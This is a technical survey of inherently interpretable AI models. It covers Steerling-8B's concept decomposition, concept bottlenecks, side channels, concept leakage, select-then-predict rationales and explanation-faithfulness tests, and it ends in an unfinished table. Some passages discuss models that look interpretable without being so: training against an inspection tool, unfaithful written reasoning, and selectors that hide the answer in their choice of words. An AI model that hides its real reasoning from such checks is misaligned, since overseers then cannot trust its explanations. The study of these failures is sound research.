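Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents an 8-billion-parameter language model that uses this calculation. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

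Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask marker hides some of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in. To write, it starts with a block of 64 masked positions, fills them in over several steps, and moves on to the next block. For each position, it computes its scores as follows:

1. A network of 32 layers produces the hidden vector h.
2. A small network, the known head, turns h into an activation between 0 and 1 for each of 33,732 concepts that had names before training began. An unknown head does the same for 101,196 concepts without names.
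3. The model multiplies each activation by that concept's learned vector and adds up the results. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones count.
4. It subtracts both sums from h. What remains is the residual.
5. It adds the known part, the unknown part and the residual, and multiplies the total by each token's weights.

Step 5 restores h exactly, so unless someone intervenes, the model's output is the same as it would be without the concept module (steps 2 to 4). Changing an activation affects the output only if the residual keeps its old value, because a recomputed residual would cancel the change. The concepts pass Gao and colleagues' test of causal necessity only if the residual stays fixed in this way.

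An earlier, stricter design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), left out the residual, so every score came only from known and unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, against 36% with it. They kept the residual but randomly dropped it during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, to reduce the model's reliance on it.

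People can name some of the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists one each for British spelling, "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. These names are post-hoc explanations, although the vectors they describe are part of the model.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable, with respect to a particular kind of explanation, if its training produces models that meet five conditions:

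| Condition | Requirement | In the library example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the output | "Library services" adds 3.6 points to the score |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of a change, within a stated tolerance | Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by 3.6 |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for changes of this kind | Activations of zero are common in training |
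| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the variable encodes | The concept responds to libraries and carries nothing else |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | The residual supplies 0.3 of 4.5 points |

A concept called "sports" that also encodes a person's gender could meet the conditions of nativeness, agreement and validity, because its effect on the score would be exactly as stated. It would fail on interpretation because its name doesn't mention gender. Madsen and colleagues add that inherent interpretability covers only questions specified in advance, and doesn't mean that people can understand every part of the network.

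Steerling-8B also traces its output to the prompt and to its training data, but these traces are weaker than the exact split into concepts. It traces output to the prompt with Integrated Gradients, one of the post-hoc methods in the IB-Forecast comparison, using the mask marker as the neutral input where the path starts. The marker stood for missing tokens during training, so it is a better starting point than an arbitrary blank. But the points along the path are blends of the marker and a real token, which the model was never trained on.

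To trace an output to training data, the system searches about 11 billion stored passages for the ones most similar to the output. Another model produced the stored representations of these passages, so a small network first translates Steerling's representation into that format. Guide Labs describes the result as the training data that "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity. A passage could be very similar to the output without having influenced it, for example if the model would have written the same sentence without training on that passage.

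### Where the concept names come from

No existing list of concepts was broad enough to label a whole training corpus, so Madsen and colleagues built one with a system called Atlas:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with free-form phrases, which gave about 14 million different tags.
2. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell together, and discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters.
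3. A language model named the remaining clusters. After several rounds of merging near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts were left, to which they added short lists for tone, demographic references and alignment.
4. They trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts and used it to label the training corpus.

The smaller model's labels are noisy. A language model rated them by how present the concept was in the passage, and they averaged 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderately present.

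Nine annotators saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept, and in 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

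This study shows that the concept names fit the labelled text, but Steerling-8B could still learn a vector that means something else. To check, Madsen and colleagues find the tokens whose scores each concept's vector raises most, and ask a language model to rate how well they match the concept's name. The average rating is 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit and 3 means that a significant number are off-topic.

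### Training a model to use the concepts

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the ordinary penalty for predicting tokens badly.

The concept loss penalises activations that disagree with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't identify the words that express the concept, so the model first computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

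Here k₁ is the concept's activation at the first token. One token with a high activation is enough to satisfy the label. For example, activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give P = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.928.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reconstruct what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts, which leaves less for the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts so that they don't encode the same information.

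Ordinary training can undermine the meaning of the names, because it encourages the model to store extra information in the activation of "library services" if doing so improves its predictions. Madsen and colleagues therefore replace the predicted activations with the true labels during training, every time at first, then half the time, and not at all by the end of the final stage. In a trial with a smaller model, the match between names and tokens was about 2.6 out of 5 when the share of replacements was reduced to zero early on, and about 3.7 when it was kept at half. Overall performance was the same in both cases, so benchmark scores would not have revealed the difference.

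### How much of the score comes from concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by the size of each part's contribution, ignoring its sign:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

For "library" in the earlier example, this is (3.7 + 0.5) / 4.5, or 93%. Steerling-8B averages 87.6% on unseen text, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%.

The 87.6% figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much the known ones contribute. In the example, known concepts supply 82% of the score, but a model could reach the same total with 10% from known concepts and the rest from unknown ones. Steerling-8B has three times as many unknown concepts as known ones and can use four times as many at once.

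Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. If known concepts add 10 points, unknown ones subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' measured share is 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. It is unclear how often this happens in Steerling-8B.

A more direct test is to remove the residual from the trained model. Guide Labs reports that this has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This result is good evidence that the two concept parts together hold most of what the model needs for those tasks, but it doesn't separate the contribution of named concepts from that of unnamed ones either.

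Even a large contribution from a named concept may be less informative than a user hopes. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) studies how examples in the prompt change Steerling-8B's answers to health questions such as "I have a headache and feel tired". The examples made the answers more overconfident, but the concepts whose contributions changed most were mainly about procedures and general reasoning, not medicine. This may correctly describe a change in style, but a doctor couldn't use it to identify which medical consideration the model had dropped.

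### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion language models of many sizes, with and without the concept module, and fitted curves relating training compute to prediction loss. They conclude that the module adds a small penalty that stays constant with scale. Ismail and colleagues had earlier compared otherwise identical models with and without a concept module at three sizes, and the benchmark scores within each pair stayed close throughout training.

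The evidence for a fixed penalty is good for small models and weaker for large ones. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest training budget in the fitted curves, and its loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the predicted 2.61. The smallest models are also a poor guide to large ones, because the concept module makes up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

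Interpretability improved with compute on all four of Madsen and colleagues' measures. Some predictions for Steerling-8B were again slightly too high. Concepts supplied 87.6% of the score rather than the predicted 91.9%, and the match between names and tokens was 3.77 rather than 3.87.

This table compares the full-size model with other organisations' models instead of a twin. The average covers seven benchmarks, including MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All scores are percentages.

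| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B scores about six points below the average of the other six models, and almost 16 points below OLMo 2. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much compute, which could explain the whole gap. They also date from 2023 to early 2025, so the table gives little evidence of how a readable model would compare with the best systems of late 2026.

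Some of Steerling-8B's weakness came from its training schedule rather than its use of concepts. The main training run hid too many tokens in the later stages, which lowered the model's MMLU score. A further stage of training, with a gentler schedule and more mathematics and code, raised that score from 29.8 to 46.4.

### Do the concepts drive the prediction?

In the library example, a reader can see that the concept "library services" made the word "library" more likely, but not why the concept's activation was 0.9. The 32 layers that produced h are as opaque as those of any other language model. Ismail and colleagues can use Integrated Gradients to estimate which words in the prompt raised an activation. This might identify "book" and "returned", but it wouldn't show how the network combined them. If a misleading cue had activated the concept, the concept would still look reasonable to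 the reader.

On the forum LessWrong, simulus worried in *simulus shortform* that training on concept labels rewards a model for displaying the expected concepts, so the model could look interpretable even though those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Safety researchers warn against this kind of training in general, because optimising a model against a tool for inspecting it can make the tool useless.

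The arithmetic answers part of this objection, because a concept with a share of 3.6 points does add that much to the score, and removing the share changes the score. But the network produces h before it computes any concepts, and h alone determines the score. Something other than the concept "library services" might therefore lead the network to produce an h that gives the word "library" a high score. The concept might then activate because of that h, in which case it would describe the decision accurately without having led to it.

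The developers reply mainly with evidence from steering, which means adding a concept's vector to the model's internal activations while it writes. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored each text on how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

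Madsen and colleagues compared steering with describing the concept in the prompt, using 72 randomly chosen concepts. Scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column is a combined score that is high only if both other scores are high.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after main training | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Description in the prompt, after main training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
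| Steering, after main training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the final stage | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but it lowered the quality of the text, while the prompt raised it. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. The final stage therefore included short phases that rewarded the model for activating a concept when its vector was injected and for choosing words typical of that concept.

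This training made steering more useful but weaker as evidence, because a model trained to write about libraries when given a certain vector may not use that vector the same way when it writes without steering. Steering also adds the vector inside the opaque layers, while the exact split applies only to the last step. Setting a concept's activation to zero at that step, with the residual held fixed, would test the explanation more directly.

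Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing some concepts and copying the activation pattern of a refusal reduced harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests from 80% to 29%. This shows that people can control the model through its concepts. It is weaker evidence about what caused the harmful answers, because imposing a refusal pattern could prevent them whatever their cause.

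An outside test was less favourable. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them, of which 144 described a medical hazard. The model recognised only 51 of the hazards. For each case, they found the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between recognised and missed hazards of that type, and then changed those activations. They tested this on the 132 hazard cases that physicians had written:

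| Change | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Recognised hazards lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Set hazard concepts to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Set random concepts to zero | 26 | 29 |

The hazard concepts had no more effect than random ones. Basu and colleagues also tried a post-hoc method on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. They shifted its internal activations by the average difference between those for recognised and missed hazards. The model then recognised 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but missed 4 of the 65 it had recognised.

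These results don't contradict the exact split, because Basu and colleagues chose concepts by their association with recognised hazards rather than by their contributions to the words the model wrote. The released version of Steerling-8B was also not trained to follow instructions, which makes it poorly suited to sorting patients. But a hospital would probably try to correct the model in much the same way, by adjusting concepts that seem relevant, and that did not work in this case.

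### Tracing a prediction to words or to circuits

Backpack models, which John Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2023, split the score in a similar way but use no named concepts. Every word in the vocabulary has 16 learned "sense vectors", which stay the same in every context. A network reads the text and decides how much weight each sense of each earlier word should get. The score for the next word is then

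score(y) = sum of weight × (sense vector · W_y)

over all the senses of all the words so far. There is no residual, so a reader can trace the whole score to particular words in the text and particular senses of them. For "She returned the book to the", one sense of "book" might add 2 points to "library". The senses have no names, and people have to work out what each one means from the words it favours. The weights also come from an opaque network, so a reader can see that a sense mattered but not why.

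The Backpack model that Hewitt and colleagues trained had 170 million parameters and predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with 124 million. This suggests that a Backpack model of that size needs roughly a third more parameters than an ordinary model to perform as well. Madsen and colleagues point out that Backpack models and other earlier designs of this kind are much smaller than Steerling-8B.

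In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to make the opaque layers themselves easier to interpret. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with nearly all of the weights fixed at zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. They then removed every unit the model didn't need for a narrow task and studied the circuit that remained.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit worked in two steps:

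1. One unit detected that there was a quotation mark, and another registered whether it was single or double.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head used the first unit to find the opening mark and copied the type from the second.

A reader can follow this circuit from input to output, which isn't possible for any prediction of Steerling-8B. But it explains only one small skill, and someone has to isolate and interpret a new circuit for every other task. Weight-sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers had not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

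### Why written reasoning gives no guarantee

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than a list of concepts or a circuit. The text can also affect the answer. If a long calculation is too hard to do in one pass, the model may have to write down intermediate results and use them.

Nothing in the architecture forces the model to use its written steps, however, because its hidden layers can reach the same answer directly from the question. Madsen and colleagues point out that standard training does not require the reasoning text to agree with the internal computation. When a score splits exactly into shares from each concept, anyone can calculate in advance how removing one share will change the score, but no such calculation exists for deleting a sentence of reasoning.

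Researchers therefore have to test each model on each kind of question to learn whether the reasoning is faithful. Siegel and colleagues found that larger models give more faithful explanations, which is encouraging, although their test can only detect omissions.

Correcting unfaithful reasoning by changing a model's internal activations also seems difficult. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether steering can make models acknowledge cues that affect their answers, using three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four types of cue. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the rate of acknowledgement changed by no more than seven percentage points, and in four of those it fell. The only clear gain was 18 points, for the largest model on one type of cue.

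## When can a built-in explanation be unfaithful?

An ordinary language model can ignore the reasoning it writes. Designers of interpretable models try to rule this out by construction, with an argument that has two premises:

1. The model's output depends only on its readable part.
2. The readable part means what its label says.

Readers can tell what a model's output depends on by reading its built-in explanation if the output depends only on that explanation and the explanation's labels are accurate. A decision tree for the cart-pole task meets both conditions, because its questions are the only route from the state to the action, and "angle" refers to a measured angle. In most designs for images and text, however, a neural network computes the explanation, and either condition can fail. An engineer can check the first condition by looking at how the parts of the model connect. The second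 depends on what the network has learned, which the connections don't show.

### How much of a decision can bypass the concepts?

A concept bottleneck satisfies the first premise unless its designers combine it with a side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe these hybrids with three functions:

c = g(x), z = h(x), y = f(c, z)

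Here x is the input, c the concepts, z the content of the side channel and y the output. In the extreme case, z is a single number that already encodes the answer, and f is a weighted sum that copies it. A reader could check every weight in f and still learn nothing about why the model gave that answer.

A side channel can also carry a choice between rules. In one design, z selects one rule from a learned list, and the model applies that rule to the concepts. The user sees a readable rule, such as "cat if whiskers and tail", but an opaque network with access to the whole image chose it.

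Debot and Marra measure a model's reliance on its side channel by running it twice. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace z with values typical of the training data as a whole, so that it carries no information about the current input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 60%. (Debot and Marra give a 95% margin of error of two percentage points for this example, but their formula gives about four.)

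Among several hybrids tested on celebrity photographs and on adding two handwritten digits, those trained only for accuracy had low scores. This held even for addition, where the concepts contain everything the task requires, and even when f was flexible enough to compute the sum from them. Ordinary training does not favor using the concepts when the model can predict equally well without them.

Using a simple f for the last step can make the problem worse, because more of the decision may shift into the side channel, which nobody can read. For example, a weighted sum of two yes-or-no concepts can't compute "exactly one of these is present", so the model has to get that combination from the side channel.

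Researchers have tried several ways to limit the side channel:

- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a model that switches off the whole side channel at random during training, so that it has to learn to manage with the concepts alone.
- Debot and Marra add a penalty for differences between the normal run and the run without side-channel information. In a model that judges whether a face is young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. In their comparison on the celebrity photographs, random switching improved independence less than the penalty did.
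- Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, restrict the side channel to a fixed number of yes-or-no values, 20 for hospital records and 100 for photographs of birds. People could still correct the model's answers by correcting its concepts.

Havasi and colleagues also estimate how complete a set of concepts is. They divide the information the concepts give about the answer by the information the concepts and the input give together. A score of 1 means the side channel has nothing to add. Debot and Marra object that a model may use its side channel heavily even when this score is high, because the score measures how much the concepts could contribute rather than how much the model uses them.

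The neural policy in GRAIL and the residual in Steerling-8B are also side channels. Their designers disclose them, but a user who sees only the named concepts cannot tell how much of a particular decision the side channels account for.

### When the choice of words gives away the answer

Select-then-predict models classify texts with two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some words, called the rationale, and a classifier predicts from those words alone. The first premise seems to hold, because the classifier has no other input.

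Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a deliberately bad model of this kind for film reviews:

1. An opaque network reads the whole review and decides whether it is positive or negative.
2. The selector passes on the first word if the decision was "positive" and the first two words if it was "negative".
3. The classifier learns to reproduce the decision from the words it receives.

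The classifier receives "The" for the review "The cast is superb" and "The plot" for "The plot makes no sense". It can match the opaque network's accuracy just by counting the words. Its output depends on the displayed words, since removing "plot" would change the answer, but they don't show why the review is negative.

A reader would notice that explanation, so Zheng and colleagues disguise it. The selector now passes on the three most positive words if the opaque network predicted "positive" and the three most negative if it predicted "negative". An invented example is the review "Superb acting, lovely music and gorgeous sets can't rescue a dull, clumsy and pointless story". After a negative prediction, the user sees "dull", "clumsy" and "pointless", which looks like an excellent explanation. A mistaken positive prediction would have produced "superb", "lovely" and "gorgeous", which looks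 just as good. In both cases, the selector chose the words to fit a prediction that the model had already made.

Zheng and colleagues argue that a flexible selector can learn to make the prediction itself and signal it to the classifier, even if nobody designed it to do so.

They then tested two trained models that rate the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the prediction stayed the same. People who checked 100 replacements judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the same rationale would still support the prediction in all 91. Yet the words selected as the rationale changed in 34% of cases for the more accurate model and 23% for the other. In the more accurate model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced, often five or more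 words away.

Graduate students who knew machine learning couldn't predict these changes. After studying ten examples, they tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences and got 45 of 80 pairs right, about as many as they would have by guessing.

The selectors in these experiments were unstable and hard to understand, but that doesn't show that either one was signalling the answer to the classifier through its choice of words. A selector that wasn't doing this could be just as unstable if the classifier could predict equally well from several different sets of words.

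### What does FRESH fix?

A year earlier, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, had proposed a method called FRESH that trains the parts separately. Its four authors include both pairs of researchers from the dispute over attention. FRESH works as follows:

1. A support model learns the task from complete texts.
2. Attention weights or gradients in the support model give every word an importance score.
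3. An extractor keeps a fixed share of each text, such as the 20% of words with the highest scores.
4. A new classifier learns the task from these extracts alone.

FRESH guarantees only that the final classifier uses nothing outside the extract. It doesn't require the importance scores to faithfully explain the support model.

This table gives each method's best F1 score, where 1 is perfect. The earlier method, by Tao Lei and colleagues, trains the selector and classifier together.

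| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Training the extractor and classifier separately removes one cause of hidden signals, because the extractor gets no reward for helping the classifier. If the extractor must also keep a fixed share of the text, it cannot signal the answer through the number of words it keeps.

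FRESH doesn't remove the disguised version of the problem, because the support model has read the whole text and made its own prediction before anyone computes the importance scores. Those scores may be higher for words that agree with that prediction. FRESH has the same sequence of parts as Zheng and colleagues' bad model, but a more sensible rule for choosing the words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show why it selected a particular rationale or how the classifier uses it.

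One possible check is to hide the selected words and try to predict the answer from their number and positions. This would expose the selector that picks one or two words. It would miss the disguised selector, which someone could catch only by looking at the words it left out. The same doubt applies to the gates in IB-Forecast.

### How concept scores carry extra information

Even concept bottlenecks without a side channel can fail the second premise because of concept leakage. Most of these models use soft concepts, which are scores between 0 and 1, instead of hard ones, which are only yes or no. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". With invented scores, it might do this:

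| Animal | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.97 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| Dog | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.03 |

Both animals have fur and a tail, so these concepts can't distinguish them. The model still separates them perfectly by checking which score is higher. A reader who sees "fur: yes, tail: yes, therefore cat" can't tell that the answer came from comparing the scores.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

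I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c stands for the hard concepts, ĉ for the soft scores, and H for the remaining uncertainty about the answer y. If cats and dogs are equally common, the hard concepts leave one bit of uncertainty, the scores leave none, and the leakage is one bit.

Concept scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. Training the concepts and the final answer together encourages this, because slight distortions in the scores are penalised only a little and improve the answer a lot. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concept network was trained without the final task. They trained it to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed, so the correct value of both concepts was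 always "no". They then froze the network and trained a second one to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. If the scores had conveyed only the correct values, the second network would have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The score for "is a 4" reflects how much an image looks like a 4, and a 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The two scores therefore give each image a rough position relative to the others, and odd and even digits tend to have different positions.

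Mahinpei and colleagues also tested some obvious remedies. In one experiment, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had labels for only two of them. The two true concepts allow a score of 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third concept. Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept didn't help, because the slot did not reliably learn it. Forcing the concept scores to be uncorrelated didn't help either, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

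### Do hard concepts solve the problem?

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard concepts on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. The concept weight sets how heavily training penalizes errors in predicting the concepts.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, parts trained separately on true concepts | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, trained together, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
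| Soft, trained together, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, each concept also predicted from earlier ones | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third model almost never produced a fully correct list of concepts, yet it identified the species as accurately as the other models. A single wrong concept makes a list incorrect, so its lists may have been mostly right. Havasi and colleagues got a more telling result by replacing the models' scores with the true concepts. The hard models improved, but the soft models trained together got worse because the correction erased the extra information in the scores.

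The last model in the table nearly closes the gap in accuracy. It predicts the concepts one at a time, so it can learn that an animal with scales has no fur.

Hard concepts greatly reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a good deal about an image. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test for leakage in which the researchers shuffle the concepts so that their names no longer fit. A model that relies on the concepts' meaning should then do no better than chance. Their own model passed, while one that reads continuous scores leaked strongly.

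A low leakage score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on how much more their predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs that represent each concept by a list of numbers scored 0.098 and 0.108. This agrees with the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations of this kind tend to leak more. The fourth design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image, so its concepts don't need to carry extra information about the answer.

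### Is leakage always harmful?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as leakage and asks whether a leaky model can still respond properly when people correct its concepts.

A bird classifier predicts species from 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers when all the concepts are set to their true values, which teaches the model to use corrected concepts together with the unlabelled numbers. It named 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further. For a typical species, 4.3 of its five largest weights matched those of the restricted model, compared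 with 4.5 between two restricted models from different training runs.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and easy to correct, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its answers. Comparing the five largest weights ignores the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and an improvement of 26 percentage points suggests that this effect is large. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a restricted model can't fully explain its predictions either when important concepts are missing. But the 22 concepts can account for the restricted model's answer even when it is wrong, which they can't do for the leaky model.

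Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that classify single images. The risk should be similar for sequential models that use continuous concept scores, such as Steerling-8B, and smaller for SCoBots, which use fixed formulas.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some models learn their concepts only through rules that connect them to the answer, without any labels for the concepts themselves. This allows reasoning shortcuts, such as the swapped meanings of "left of" and "right of" that GRAIL's designers wanted to prevent. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that follows the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose the car learns to report a red light whenever it detects either one, and never reports a pedestrian:

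| What is on the road | What the car reports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go |
| Red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian and red light | red light | stop |

Every action is correct, so neither training nor testing on this task would reveal the fault. But the explanation "I stopped because of a red light" is false whenever there is a pedestrian but no red light. If someone later adds an emergency rule that lets the car proceed when there are no pedestrians, then in an emergency the car will report no pedestrian and drive on even with a person on the road.

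The original rule constrains the concepts only weakly. The four possible reports are nothing, a pedestrian, a red light, and both. An empty road must produce the report "nothing", but each of the other three situations can produce any of the other three reports and still make the car stop. So there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign the concepts that give perfect actions, and only one of them is correct.

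A second task can rule out many of these. If the car must also sound its horn exactly when there is a pedestrian, the number falls to four. The car then has to report pedestrians correctly, but it can still be wrong about red lights whenever a pedestrian is present.

Marconato and colleagues review many other remedies. The most direct is to label the concepts in some of the training examples, which is expensive. Another is to require that the concepts contain enough information to reconstruct the input, which penalizes merging pedestrians and red lights into one concept. Designers can also restrict what the network can learn, for example by processing each object separately. If the ambiguity remains, they can train several models that all satisfy the rules and treat a concept as uncertain where the models disagree. Marconato and colleagues conclude that preventing shortcuts without substantial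 labelling is still an open problem. The language-model functions that guide GRAIL are a cheap substitute for labels, but they can contain mistakes.

### Why do tests of faithfulness disagree?

If the design can't guarantee faithfulness, someone has to test for it, and different tests can give opposite results for the same explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common criteria in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two of the criteria are simpler versions of the deletion measures used on forecasters. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the selected words remain (lower is better), and comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are deleted (higher is better).

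Suppose a model scores how positive the review "Superb, hardly dull" is. It gives 0.9 to the whole text, 0.9 to "superb", 0.8 to "hardly dull", and 0.5 to either "hardly" or "superb dull". One explanation selects "superb" and another selects "hardly":

| Selected word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| hardly | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

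The first criterion selects "superb" because that word is enough to produce the score, and the second selects "hardly" because removing it lowers the score more. Both choices describe the model correctly.

The third criterion, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each input a number. It measures how well those numbers predict the change in the score when the inputs change. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight criteria in all and find that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, which responses they count as favourable, and how they combine the results. They argue that these differences aren't measurement errors. A list of highlighted words could be meant to show which words are sufficient for the prediction or which are necessary for it, so "faithful" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the list is meant to show.

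Their main case is the notice of principal reasons that a US lender must send when it refuses credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by dividing the gap between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, an applicant reading the notice would have no reason to check it.

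Testing one factor at a time isn't always better. If two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so the test would show that neither matters. Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a criterion that suits how the explanation will be used, and stating which one was chosen.

Deletion tests can favour a post-hoc explanation over a built-in one. In *This Reads Like That*, Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023) built a text classifier that compares each review with prototypes. To show which words matter, they repeatedly delete the word whose removal lowers the similarity most. These highlights had a comprehensiveness of 52.9 percentage points, compared with 19.1 for the rationales of a select-then-predict model, and better sufficiency. But the highlighting method picks words whose deletion has a large effect, which is close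 to what comprehensiveness measures. The select-then-predict model may also have found other suitable words once the first ones were deleted. Its classifier still used only the words in its rationale, as its design guarantees.

### What does each design guarantee?

The guarantees are real, but they cover less than the word "interpretable" suggests:

| Design | What the design guarantees | What someone still has to test |
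|---|---|---|
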